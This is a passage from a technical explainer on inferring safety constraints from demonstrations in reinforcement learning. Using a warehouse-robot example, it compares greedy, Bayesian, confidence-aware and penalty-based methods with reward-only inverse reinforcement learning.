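times what the best $i$ candidates together could remove. This is all of it for one step, three quarters for two steps, and never less than about 63%. The reason is that the best $i$ candidates would between them close the whole remaining gap, so at least one of them closes an $i$-th of it, and the program always picks a candidate at least as good as that one.

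The bound applies to the probability removed, but the gap in likelihood between the greedy and best constraints can be much larger. If the best pair removes 99% of the probability, two greedy steps could remove as little as 74%. With ten demonstrations, the best pair would make them $10^{20}$ times as likely, while the greedy pair might make them only 780,000 times as likely.

The stopping rule uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which here measures how far the distribution of routes in the recordings is from the distribution the model predicts. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood because the likelihood of a set of recordings depends on how many there are. A constraint that rules out no demonstrations but removes a share $p$ of the remaining probability lowers the KL divergence by exactly $-\ln(1-p)$. Their preferred threshold for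 this decrease is 0.1, which with natural logarithms means that a constraint must remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability.

The program can therefore miss a constraint on a place that nobody wants to visit. The bay that adds 5 minutes to a trip accounts for 0.7% of the predicted routes, so the program leaves it open. After 1,000 recorded trips, the likelihood would favour a constraint by more than 800 to 1, but the program would still leave the bay open, because the threshold does not depend on the number of recordings. More recordings do protect against false constraints. In the example with eight detours, closing one unused aisle removes an eighth of the predicted routes, which is enough to pass the threshold, but after 100 trips every aisle would almost certainly have been used.

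### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the program on a simulated 9 by 9 grid. An agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and prefers short routes. Certain cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true grid had forbidden states, actions and features, while the learner started from a version with nothing forbidden. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly inferred a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints.

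The learner missed one forbidden action, the diagonal move up and to the left. The goal lies to the right, so an agent that wants a short route would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed. This is the same situation as the third row of the warehouse table. This failure is the experiment's most important result for anyone who hopes to recover safety rules this way, because the learner fit the demonstrations well while missing a real prohibition.

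They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and repeated each combination on ten fresh sets of demonstrations. They measured the share of inferred constraints that were false. This share rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the recordings closely but many of its constraints were false, so a close match does not show that the constraints are right. The measure does not count true constraints that the program misses, such as the diagonal move.

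The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked across a room to a fixed goal, around an obstacle on the floor. The learner had the reward from earlier walks through the empty room and a map of the floor in cells one foot square, but no information about the obstacle. It found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but also marked three cells that were not part of it.

The program also left some of the obstacle's own cells open. Once it had forbidden the first few, hardly any predicted route still reached the others, so forbidding them would not have passed the threshold. This does little harm to a robot making the same trip, but one with a different start and goal might have a good reason to cross one of those cells. Lowering the threshold would forbid them too, but Scobee and Sastry expect that it would also add more false constraints.

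### A distribution over constraints

The program returns one set of constraints, even when several explain the recordings equally well. The seven squares on the warehouse crossing can be labelled in 128 ways, and the ten recordings are equally likely under the 127 that forbid at least one square. The greedy program would pick one of the seven squares, by whatever rule it uses to break ties, and then stop, because forbidding more squares would not make the recordings any more likely.

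A Bayesian learner keeps the whole distribution over combinations of forbidden squares. If all 128 combinations were equally probable beforehand, the learner becomes almost certain that some square is forbidden, while the probability for any particular square is 50.4%. If the designer instead believed that each square independently had a 1% chance of being forbidden, the probability for each square is 14.7%. Ten thousand further detours would not change either number. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which Scobee and Sastry assumed was uniform and then dropped from the calculation.

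Real problems have too many combinations of constraints to list. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) explores them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, according to Liu and colleagues. This method starts from some set of constraints and proposes a small change, such as flipping one square. If the new set is more probable, it accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new set's probability divided by the current set's. In the long run, it spends time on each set in proportion to that set's probability.

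Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. It also works from fragments of trajectories, or even separate state-action pairs, so a camera that covers only part of the warehouse floor would still be useful. The distribution can guide what to record next, an idea that Qiu and colleagues pursued in 2025 by choosing the start and goal. A robot can also use it to plan cautiously around squares whose status is unclear.

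### Asking for a level of confidence

Many Bayesian methods average their distribution over constraints into a single constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that this average is not guaranteed to be at least as strict as the true constraint and is not sensitive to the number of demonstrations. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

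They explain the idea with a car changing lanes. Let $\phi$ be the share of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. Since $\phi$ is unknown, the learner represents it with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of favourable and unfavourable cases, plus one each. With 9 favourable cases out of 10, the average estimate of $\phi$ is 0.83, but $\phi$ has a 90% probability of being above only 0.69. With 90 out of 100, the average rises to 0.89 and the 90% lower bound rises to 0.85. The learner uses this lower bound, so a small set of demonstrations gives a strict constraint and a larger set relaxes it.

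In practice, a neural network produces fractional counts by comparing a new trajectory with each demonstration. Training adjusts the network until the demonstrations become likely under the resulting constraint. The 90% is therefore only as reliable as the network's counts. Where the network has no evidence, the Beta distribution is flat and the 90% figure is 0.1, so a cautious learner would treat an unfamiliar place as unsafe. In principle, this is the opposite of the greedy program's threshold, which leaves unattractive places open. The cautious learner would keep the robot away from an open shaft in a corner of the warehouse, but also from every harmless corner that the workers never visit.

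The same paper uses this strictness to test whether the demonstrations are sufficient. The user also specifies the reward that the final policy must reach. If the strict constraint makes every trip take 9 minutes and the user needs 7, the method requires more recordings. The learner then infers a looser constraint at the same confidence level and tries again.

### Random outcomes

The likelihood rule can be badly wrong when outcomes are random, because it assigns probabilities to whole routes, including the parts decided by chance. Suppose another errand takes 20 minutes by the stairs. The goods lift usually takes as long, but one time in a hundred it saves 10 minutes. A learner using this rule weights the lucky case by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and predicts that workers will take the lift on 99.5% of trips. Each trip by the stairs then supports a ban on the lift by 222 to 1. But workers can't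 choose the lucky outcome, and the lift saves only 0.1 minutes on average, so a trip by the stairs should support a ban by only 2.1 to 1.

The correction is to use *maximum causal entropy*, which lets each choice depend only on what has already happened. As McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, write it, the value $Q_t$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$ at time $t$, and the value $V_t$ of being in that state, are

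$$Q_t(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x')\big], \qquad V_t(x) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_t(x,a)}$$

where $x'$ is the next state and the sum covers the permitted actions. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $e^{Q_t(x,a) - V_t(x)}$. Chance now enters as an average inside $Q_t$, so an unlikely stroke of luck no longer dominates. The learner starts at the last time step and works backwards, and the same pass also shows how much each candidate constraint would raise the likelihood. The amount of computation grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as in the method for predictable outcomes.

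Random outcomes also call for a different kind of constraint, because even a careful worker may slip on a wet floor and slide into the bay. McPherson and colleagues use *chance constraints*, which forbid any action whose probability of ending in state $x$ exceeds a limit $\psi(x)$. A limit of 0 forbids any risk of ending in $x$, and a limit of 1 forbids nothing. Lowering the limit never reduces the likelihood of the recordings as long as every recorded step is still permitted. The learner therefore picks the lowest limit that meets this condition and leaves at least one action available in each neighbouring state. The limit is meant to capture how much risk the experts tolerate, but a single reckless trip is enough to raise it for everyone.

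They tested the method with 100 demonstrations on a simulated grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The limit was 0.25 for every forbidden cell, so an agent could pass beside one and risk a slip but could not aim for it. They fixed this value in advance, so the test does not show how well the method learns risk tolerance. The first five constraints the program selected were correct, but the sixth was wrong. Other true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered, and the program instead chose a cell on the edge of that area.

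Scobee and Sastry had suggested another treatment in their appendix, based on how people collect demonstrations. If people submit only their successful trips, and a risky step ends in the bay one time in ten, then a tenth of the attempts at that step will be missing from the recordings. The learner can allow for this by removing the outcomes that would never have been submitted and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

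A 2026 method by Papadopoulos and Vouros uses the same kind of values to guide behaviour when the learner is unsure which states are safe. It raises $Q$ for demonstrated state-action pairs and keeps it lower elsewhere, on average over the possible outcomes and the uncertainty about safety. They aim for a policy that rarely leaves demonstrated behaviour but can find actions likely to lead back if it ends up somewhere probably unsafe. A hard constraint that only rules states out doesn't help a robot get back once it has entered one.

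### When a demonstration breaks the rule

Suppose that nine of the ten workers walk around the bay and one, in a hurry, goes through it. A hard constraint against crossing the bay then has a likelihood of zero, because the recordings include a crossing. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that otherwise it may infer something less restrictive. But having no constraint also explains the recordings poorly, since workers who cared only about the 2 minutes would produce these ten trips about four times in a billion.

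A penalty fits the recordings much better. If entering the bay is as bad for the workers as losing 4.2 minutes, the model predicts nine detours for every crossing, and the recordings become about nine million times as likely as they are with no penalty. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) takes this approach, with penalties of different sizes on actions, states and features. But a penalty only discourages entry, so a robot on a more urgent errand might still cross the bay.

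People can also rate the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person sorts the recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The learner assumes that the probability of a person preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference in average reward per step. For each feature, it infers whether the feature is a constraint and how serious a violation is, expressed as a weight. The plain preference model treats all gaps between groups as equal, so the user also states their relative sizes. Without this, the model cannot distinguish a trip that clips the edge of the bay from one that knocks over a shelf.

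When the program compares recordings with one another, the sum over all possible routes drops out, so it does not have to compute a new policy for each constraint it considers. In one simulated test, a moving point had to avoid two regions, one with ten times the penalty of the other, and the learner had to infer both penalties from three groups of trajectories. Papadimitriou and Brown report that, across their experiments, the method inferred constraints of differing severity more accurately than earlier methods did. It also needs more input, because someone has to recognise and label the bad trips, and a warehouse foreman who could do that could probably have written the rule down.

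### Counting better alternatives without weighing them

A method from October 2026 returns to the yes-or-no argument. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network, as Anwar and colleagues did in 2020, but without recordings of unsafe behaviour or trial and error. Their program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the actions, and predicts the result with a model of the dynamics learned from the same demonstrations. It scores each version by adding the reward over the stretch to an estimate of the reward still to come. If the altered version scores higher than the original, the program keeps it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

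Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is correct when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, by the same reasoning as for any better plan that a demonstrator passes up. Neither condition holds exactly with real demonstrators and learned models, and they treat the test as an approximation. The test also ignores the size of the improvement, so an alternative that saves a second counts as much as one that saves two minutes. On the maximum-entropy account, the two-minute saving is much stronger evidence. Tiny improvements are also the ones most likely to result from a slightly careless demonstrator or an error in the model.

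The proof shows only that at least one step of the altered stretch is forbidden, but training raises the average penalty over all of its steps. Zhang and colleagues defend this by checking the examples against the true constraints in their simulations, where a large share of the steps were forbidden. In four simulated mazes, they compared the regions each method marked as unsafe with the true ones, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for the main competing method, which also received data from policies that could break the constraint. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison measures whether a method forbids the right places but not whether it would forbid the right amount.

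## How a reward-only learner explains avoidance away

Every method so far can explain the workers' detours by a prohibition. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot, because it returns only a reward. It must explain the same ten recordings by the workers' preferences or their carelessness. They may dislike the bay, like the route around it, or pay little attention to time.

Carelessness is a poor explanation when there are only two routes. Lowering $\beta$ in the maximum-entropy formula raises the chance of the longer route to at most one half, so ten detours in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Carelessness is a better explanation when detours outnumber crossings. With one crossing and eight separate detours, workers who ignored time would avoid the bay on 89% of trips and have a 31% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. A designer who accepts this explanation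 learns nothing about the bay, and the robot will cross it.

A bonus for taking the detour fits the recordings exactly as well as a penalty for entering the bay, but the two lead to different behaviour on other trips. If the bonus for using the corridor beside the bay were worth 3 minutes of travel time, the robot would go up to 3 minutes out of its way to collect it. If it could collect the bonus on every lap and a lap took less than 3 minutes, it would circle forever. It would also have no reason to avoid the bay when the alternative was some other aisle, whereas a penalty on the bay would still apply there and is the closest a reward can come to a prohibition.

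### A penalty of 2.9 minutes

Suppose the learner knows that the workers want short trips, takes $\beta = 1$, and adds an unknown penalty of $w$ minutes for entering the bay. The crossing then has a total reward of $-4 - w$ and the detour still has $-6$, so

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2-w}}$$

The probability of ten detours is the tenth power of this, which keeps rising as $w$ grows. The best-fitting penalty is therefore infinite, and the learner needs a prior to arrive at a finite one. A standard normal prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute, treats large penalties as unlikely. The most probable penalty then maximises

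$$10 \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{2-w}} - \frac{w^2}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 10/(1+e^{w-2})$, and the solution is about 2.9 minutes.

Now suppose building work lengthens the corridor, so the detour takes 12 minutes while the crossing still takes 4. Crossing saves 8 minutes but carries a penalty of 2.9, so the model's probability of crossing is $1/(1+e^{-5.1})$, or about 99%. A robot with a hard constraint would take the detour every time.

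More recordings raise the penalty, but slowly.

| Detours recorded | Most probable penalty | Chance of crossing when it saves 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 minutes | 99% |
| 100 | 5.0 minutes | 95% |
| 1,000 | 7.0 minutes | 74% |
| 10,000 | 9.0 minutes | 27% |

Ten times as many recordings add only about 2 minutes to the inferred penalty. Once the penalty is large enough to make the detour nearly certain, another detour gives little reason to raise it further. A wider prior has the same effect as more recordings. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, ten detours give the same 7.0-minute penalty as a thousand detours with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

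The standard normal prior is only an example, and a designer who suspected a safety rule would choose a wider one. The width would then determine the inferred penalty, because the recorded detours are almost equally likely under any large penalty. The ten detours have a probability of 99.7% under a 10-minute penalty and 100% under a prohibition. The two would lead to different behaviour only on an errand where crossing saved close to 10 minutes or more, and nobody has recorded one.

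The small penalty might even be correct. If the bay is merely cold and draughty, the workers would put up with it to save 8 minutes, and they would want the robot to cross too. A finite penalty implies that saving enough time would justify crossing, but the ten recordings are not enough to tell whether that is true.

### Budgets that no reward can reproduce

In the warehouse example, the problem with the penalty is its size. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove two results about cases where no size is right, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Both proofs use the same constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has one state, two actions and a separate budget for each action.

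Suppose warehouse workers leave the dock by a north door or a south door, and the floor behind each door is worn. To limit the wear, each door may take at most half the trips on average. The only policy that meets both limits is an even split, as if each worker tossed a fair coin.

IRL looks for a reward that makes the even split optimal. Such a reward must value the doors equally, since otherwise every worker would do better by always using the preferred door. Always going north is then optimal too, but it sends twice the permitted traffic over the north floor. So in this CMDP, every reward IRL could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraint. This can happen because an MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a budget can require a random one.

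The other result is that a penalty shared by several demonstrators can fail to explain their behavior, even when the learner knows exactly what each of them wants. Suppose the two doors are equally quick in the morning, but the south door saves a minute in the afternoon. Because of the budgets, both shifts split their trips evenly. Explaining the morning shift requires equal penalties on the two doors, while explaining the afternoon shift requires the south door's penalty to be a minute larger than the other door's, so no shared penalty explains both.

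These proofs don't rule out every reward-only learner. The first shows that an unsafe policy is among the optimal ones, but a robot that breaks ties at random would split its trips evenly and be safe. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) generalize this result in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They guarantee a single best solution by adding a strictly convex term to the objective, such as the entropy bonus that maximum-entropy methods use. If some policy satisfies the constraints with a little room to spare, the constrained problem then has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with a suitable penalty.

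But the suitable penalty depends on the reward, as it did with the 12-minute detour. One of their examples has two actions, the second worth 2 points more than the first, and a rule that limits the second to at most 75% of choices rather than prohibiting it. With an entropy bonus, an unconstrained agent would choose the second action 88% of the time. A penalty of 0.9 reduces this to exactly 75%. If a new task made the second action worth 3 points more, the agent would choose it 89% of the time under the same penalty. Keeping it at 75% would require a penalty of 1.9.

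### A large enough penalty for a hard constraint

The even split at the two doors arises only because the constraints are budgets. With a hard constraint, a demonstrator never needs to randomise, and in a finite model a single penalty can explain any number of demonstrators.

To see this, consider the policies that always take the same action in the same state. A finite model has finitely many of them, and one of them is always optimal when there are no constraints. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of such a policy, $v(\pi)$ the expected number of times it breaks the constraint, and $G^*$ the most that any policy can earn without breaking it. (With discounting, both totals are finite even if the task never ends.) A penalty of $M$ per violation makes every offending policy worse than the best permitted one if

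$$M > \frac{G(\pi) - G^*}{v(\pi)} \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } v(\pi) > 0$$

There are finitely many such policies, so some finite $M$ is enough. Each demonstrator with a different reward has its own such threshold, and a single penalty above all the thresholds explains every demonstrator's behavior.

Any penalty above 2 minutes makes the detour the better plan on the original errand, and any penalty above 8 minutes does so on the lengthened one. The division by $v(\pi)$ matters when a violation is possible but not certain. Suppose a path along a wet floor saves 2 minutes but has a 1 in 100 chance of sliding the robot into the bay. On average, that path incurs a hundredth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 200 minutes to keep the robot off it.

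If we assume that the workers choose the best plan, their recordings show that the penalty is above 2. The recordings do not establish the 8 or the 200, which depend on errands and floors the workers may never encounter. A designer can supply the missing number by setting an upper limit on the time a crossing could save. If no crossing anywhere in the building could save more than half an hour, a penalty of 31 minutes deters every deliberate crossing, and one above 3,000 also deters every path with at least a 1 in 100 risk. A penalty that large is in effect a prohibition. It comes from the designer's judgment that nothing the robot might gain will justify entering the bay, rather than from the demonstrations.

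Lindner and colleagues tested how a learned penalty behaves when the task changes. In a driving simulator, they trained a learner on synthetic trips that turned left or right at an intersection, then gave it a reward for going straight. Even before the task changed, the IRL policies ignored rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and keeping a distance from other cars, though they usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward. On the new task they broke the constraints much more often, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

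In the same study, Lindner and colleagues tested three versions of IRL on 10 by 10 grids, where budgets limited how often an agent could visit ten of the cells. One version was given every demonstrator's true reward and had to learn only a shared penalty. None of the three learned safe policies, even on the kind of task they had trained on. This result is less relevant to the storage bay, because with budgets a shared penalty of the right size may not exist.

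### Working out the penalty again for each task

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) briefly respond to the result about shared penalties. They argue that the result does not apply to their method because it learns one constraint from several tasks but scales that constraint separately for each. They add that the result helps explain why running plain IRL on the pooled demonstrations is not enough.

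The scale is a multiplier $\lambda$, and the method finds it by trial. The program trains a policy $\pi$ on the reward $r - \lambda c$, measures the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi, c)$, and adjusts the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J(\pi, c) - \delta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\delta$ is the permitted cost. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls, though never below zero, while it has cost to spare. Suppose that $c$ is 1 for entering the bay and $\delta$ is zero. On the original errand, the multiplier climbs until it passes 2 and the robot stops crossing. On the lengthened one it climbs past 8.

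A constraint and a penalty both subtract a cost from the reward, but a learned penalty keeps the size that fitted the old errands. A constraint records only where the cost applies and how much of it is allowed, so the robot uses this procedure to work out the size again whenever the errand changes. In the two-door example, a cost of 1 on each trip through the south door, with a multiplier of 0 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, makes the even split optimal for both shifts.

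The reply covers the setting that Kim and colleagues study, which has a single true constraint. The two-door example has two, which would matter if there were a third shift. If the north door saved a minute at night and the night workers still split their trips evenly, a cost on the south door could not explain why they didn't all go north, whatever the multipliers, because multipliers can't be negative. The learner would need a separate constraint for each door.

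### What plain IRL does well

Finding the multiplier has its own price. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) nests three searches inside one another. The outermost looks for a cost function, the next for the multiplier that enforces it, and the innermost for the best policy given both. Writing $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy, the whole problem is

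$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \,\big]$$

A poor result at any level misleads the others, which makes the training unstable.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the middle search is often redundant. Suppose the set of candidate cost functions is a *convex cone*, which here means that if it contains $c$ it also contains every non-negative multiple of $c$. Then $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate, and the program can look for it directly:

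$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi}\; \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c) \,\big]$$

This is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. In the warehouse, the program would learn a penalty of a little over 2 for entering the bay, instead of a cost of 1 and a multiplier of a little over 2.

Their main change to IRL is to keep the learned cost mostly positive, so that it can discourage the agent from going somewhere but hardly ever attract it. This nearly rules out the explanation that the workers like the detour. They also push the cost towards zero wherever the demonstrators went, since those places are presumably safe. The learned cost keeps changing during training while the known reward stays fixed, so the policy may settle too early on ignoring the constraint. To counter this, they estimate future reward and future cost with separate networks and periodically reset the last layer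 of the policy network.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on other researchers' simulated benchmarks for constraint learning, which involve continuous movements. They report that it performed as well as or better than earlier methods, including ones that solve the constrained problem explicitly. It is also easier to implement and tune. Because it is a form of IRL, it can use advances from that larger field, such as learning entirely from recordings without letting the agent try things out. That would matter in a warehouse with no accurate simulator.

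This is good evidence that the constrained inner search is unnecessary for reproducing safe behaviour on the task that produced the demonstrations, where a penalty fitted to the demonstrations has the right size by construction. Their stated aim is also to extract safety constraints that can guide the learning of other tasks. The equivalence doesn't extend to a task with a different reward, because the theorem assumes that $r$ is the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

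### Reward correction compared with constraint inference

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine when the simplification is safe. In the simplified approach, which they call *inverse reward correction*, the learner looks for a term $\Delta r$ that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal for $r + \Delta r$, with no constraint. They compare this with ICRL, where the learner looks for a cost function that makes the policy optimal in a CMDP. Because many correction terms or cost functions can fit, they ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set.

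The two sets differ in what the learner must know about each action the demonstrator never takes. A reward correction qualifies if it makes every such action no better than the demonstrator's own behaviour. A correction of −2 for entering the bay qualifies because it makes the crossing exactly as good as the detour. Larger penalties, such as −3 or −300, also qualify.

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the learner first has to work out whether an action the demonstrator avoided would have earned more of the known reward. If so, the learner infers that the action has a higher constraint cost than the demonstrator's behaviour, since the demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. If not, the avoidance gives the learner no evidence of a higher cost. An open shaft in the corner of a warehouse therefore stays unmarked if going there would have earned no extra reward.

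Finding out which untaken actions are better takes extra data. Yue and colleagues assume a learner that can sample every state and action equally often, and bound the number of samples as follows:

$$\text{reward correction: } \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2 R^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad \text{ICRL: } \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

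$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the ICRL bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The constant $\sigma$ also grows as the smallest non-zero difference in reward between an action and the demonstrator's behaviour shrinks. A shortcut that saves one second is hard to tell apart from one that loses a second, but ICRL must distinguish them to know whether avoiding the shortcut is evidence of a constraint. Both formulas are upper limits, so they do not prove that ICRL always needs more data. They are consistent with Hugessen and colleagues' finding that the simpler method is easier to train in practice.

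The advantage reverses when the learner applies its result in a new setting. According to Yue and colleagues, a difference in rewards or in the effects of actions can cancel a learned correction. In the lengthened detour, for example, the 8 minutes saved outweigh the correction of 2.9. A cost function learned by ICRL still guarantees safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, because the new planning problem treats the cost as a constraint. Yue and colleagues also specify how similar the two environments must be for the new policy to be close to the best permitted one, and experiments in several environments supported both sides of the comparison.

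A learned constraint carries over the priority of only those rules the demonstrators visibly obeyed. The guarantee does not extend to hazards like the open shaft, so a new errand to that corner would have no more protection than under reward correction.

The choice between correcting the reward and learning a constraint depends on what the robot will do after training. If it will run only the recorded errands, reward correction needs less data and loses little. If it will also run errands where breaking the constraint would save more, it needs the constraint, or at least a penalty whose size was chosen deliberately.

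### Learning the reward when the constraints are known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the opposite case, in which the learner is given the constraints and must infer the reward. A warehouse manager might provide a list of forbidden areas and ask what the workers are trying to achieve, so that a robot could pursue the same goals in another building with different rules. The constraints make part of the reward impossible to recover, much as the size of a penalty cannot be recovered from the recordings.

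Even without constraints, IRL can't recover the reward completely. If every state $s$ has an arbitrary number $\eta(s)$, adding $\eta(s) - \gamma\eta(s')$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change the best policy. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for $\eta$ of the starting state, so every route from that state gains the same amount. This change is called *potential shaping*. Cao and colleagues showed that under the maximum-entropy model it is the only ambiguity left if there are no constraints and the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

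An active constraint, one that the demonstrator uses to its full limit, adds another ambiguity. For example, an action may be worth 2 points more than the alternative but be capped at 75% of choices. A learner that ignores the cap sees the demonstrator choose the action 75% of the time and infers that it is worth only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, points more. A learner that knows about the cap infers only that the difference is at least 1.1. The true value of 2 fits, but so does 200, because the cap would hold the share at 75% either way.

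The ambiguity does no harm while the cap stays in place, but the learned reward may be reused after the cap changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every reward IRL could return leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward, under all slightly different transition probabilities and every possible constraint limit, if and only if IRL recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The constant does not matter in their tasks, which never end, because adding the same amount to every step favours no policy. It would matter in the warehouse, where a shorter trip has fewer steps. Recovering the reward only up to potential shaping is not enough, because the shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them.

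If any reward is allowed, this condition always fails in a model with more than one state. The designer therefore has to restrict the reward, for example to weighted sums of chosen features such as minutes walked and boxes delivered. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that IRL then recovers the reward exactly if no nonzero weighted sum of the features can be written as potential shaping plus a weighted sum of the constraint costs. A designer who knows the transition probabilities and the constraint costs can check this by computing matrix ranks.

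In the warehouse, the condition rules out a feature for being in the bay if the constraint also covers the bay. With such a feature, a liking for the bay and a strict rule against it could cancel out, leaving the recordings unchanged. To tell motive from rule, the designer has to assume beforehand that the workers neither like nor dislike the bay itself.

They tested this on a 6 by 6 grid where the agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two areas. The learners received the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. Some learners could assign rewards only to the 20 edge cells, which satisfies the condition, and others could assign them to all 36 cells, which doesn't. The table shows how much each learner's behaviour differed from that of an agent with the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2.

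| Learner | Rewards allowed on | Difference under the original limits | Difference after lifting the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | Edge cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the constraints | All cells | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the constraints | Edge cells | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the constraints | All cells | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The last row is the one to compare with the warehouse penalty. With enough freedom in its reward, a learner that did not model constraints separately came within 0.009 of the right behaviour, so a test on the original task would have found little wrong. Once the constraints were removed, its error was 30 times larger, because it had learned them as part of its reward and kept following them. The learner limited to edge cells did worse on the original task because its reward could not represent the restricted areas.

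In this experiment, the reward-only learner kept avoiding places that had become permitted, while the warehouse robot entered a place that was still forbidden. Both errors come from using a single number for what the demonstrator wants and what they may do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could separate the two because they knew the constraints in advance, and the ICL methods can because they are given the reward.

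## Why learners forbid too much, and what several tasks add

A learner that knows the reward can interpret the workers' detour around the storage bay, but it must also decide how to treat places the workers had no reason to visit. Suppose the warehouse has a side room, and going from the dock to the bench through it would take 9 minutes. The floor of the bay is weak, while the side room is safe but out of the way. Nobody enters either place in the recordings.

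The workers' avoidance of the bay stands out because crossing it would save 2 minutes, but a learner can still close the side room too. Many methods compare the workers with a model that acts partly at random, so it sometimes enters any place it can reach. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing off limits, the maximum-entropy model sends 88% of trips across the bay, 12% along the detour and 0.6% through the side room. Once the learner closes the bay, the side room's share rises to 4.7%. The workers never use the side room in the recordings, so closing it as well brings the model closer to them.

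Kim and colleagues argue that a learner with one task therefore tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, rather than only what is unsafe. In this example, Scobee and Sastry's 9.5% threshold would keep the learner from forbidding the side room. A neural network that assigns a cost to every square has no such threshold unless the designer adds one.

The mistake is hard to notice because a robot that avoids the side room does the recorded errand perfectly, and fails only when somebody asks it to fetch something from there. More recordings of the same errand correct the mistake slowly, if at all. Workers with $\beta = 1$ would pass through the side room about once in 21 trips, but workers with $\beta = 3$ would do so about once in 8,100. A single recording of an errand to the side room corrects the mistake, because the worker who goes there shows that it is permitted.

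### What to assume about unvisited places

Until somebody records such an errand, the designer needs a default. One choice is to forbid only as much as the demonstrations require. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this choice formally, with the rule already described for ICRL: an untaken action gets a higher cost only if it would earn more of the known reward. (Their informal explanation also counts a different route with equal reward as a violation, but the formal definition leaves it open.)

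This default leaves the side room open, but it also leaves open any real hazard that offers no advantage. In two of the four simulated grids that Yue and colleagues used, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells did not affect the best route.

The opposite choice is to allow only what the demonstrations show to be safe, which keeps the robot out of both open shafts and harmless corners. Which error is worse depends on the building. If the unvisited parts are likely to contain serious hazards, refusing too many errands matters less, since a worker can do them instead. But if the workers use 60 of 500 squares and almost all the others are harmless, the robot will be useless for most new work.

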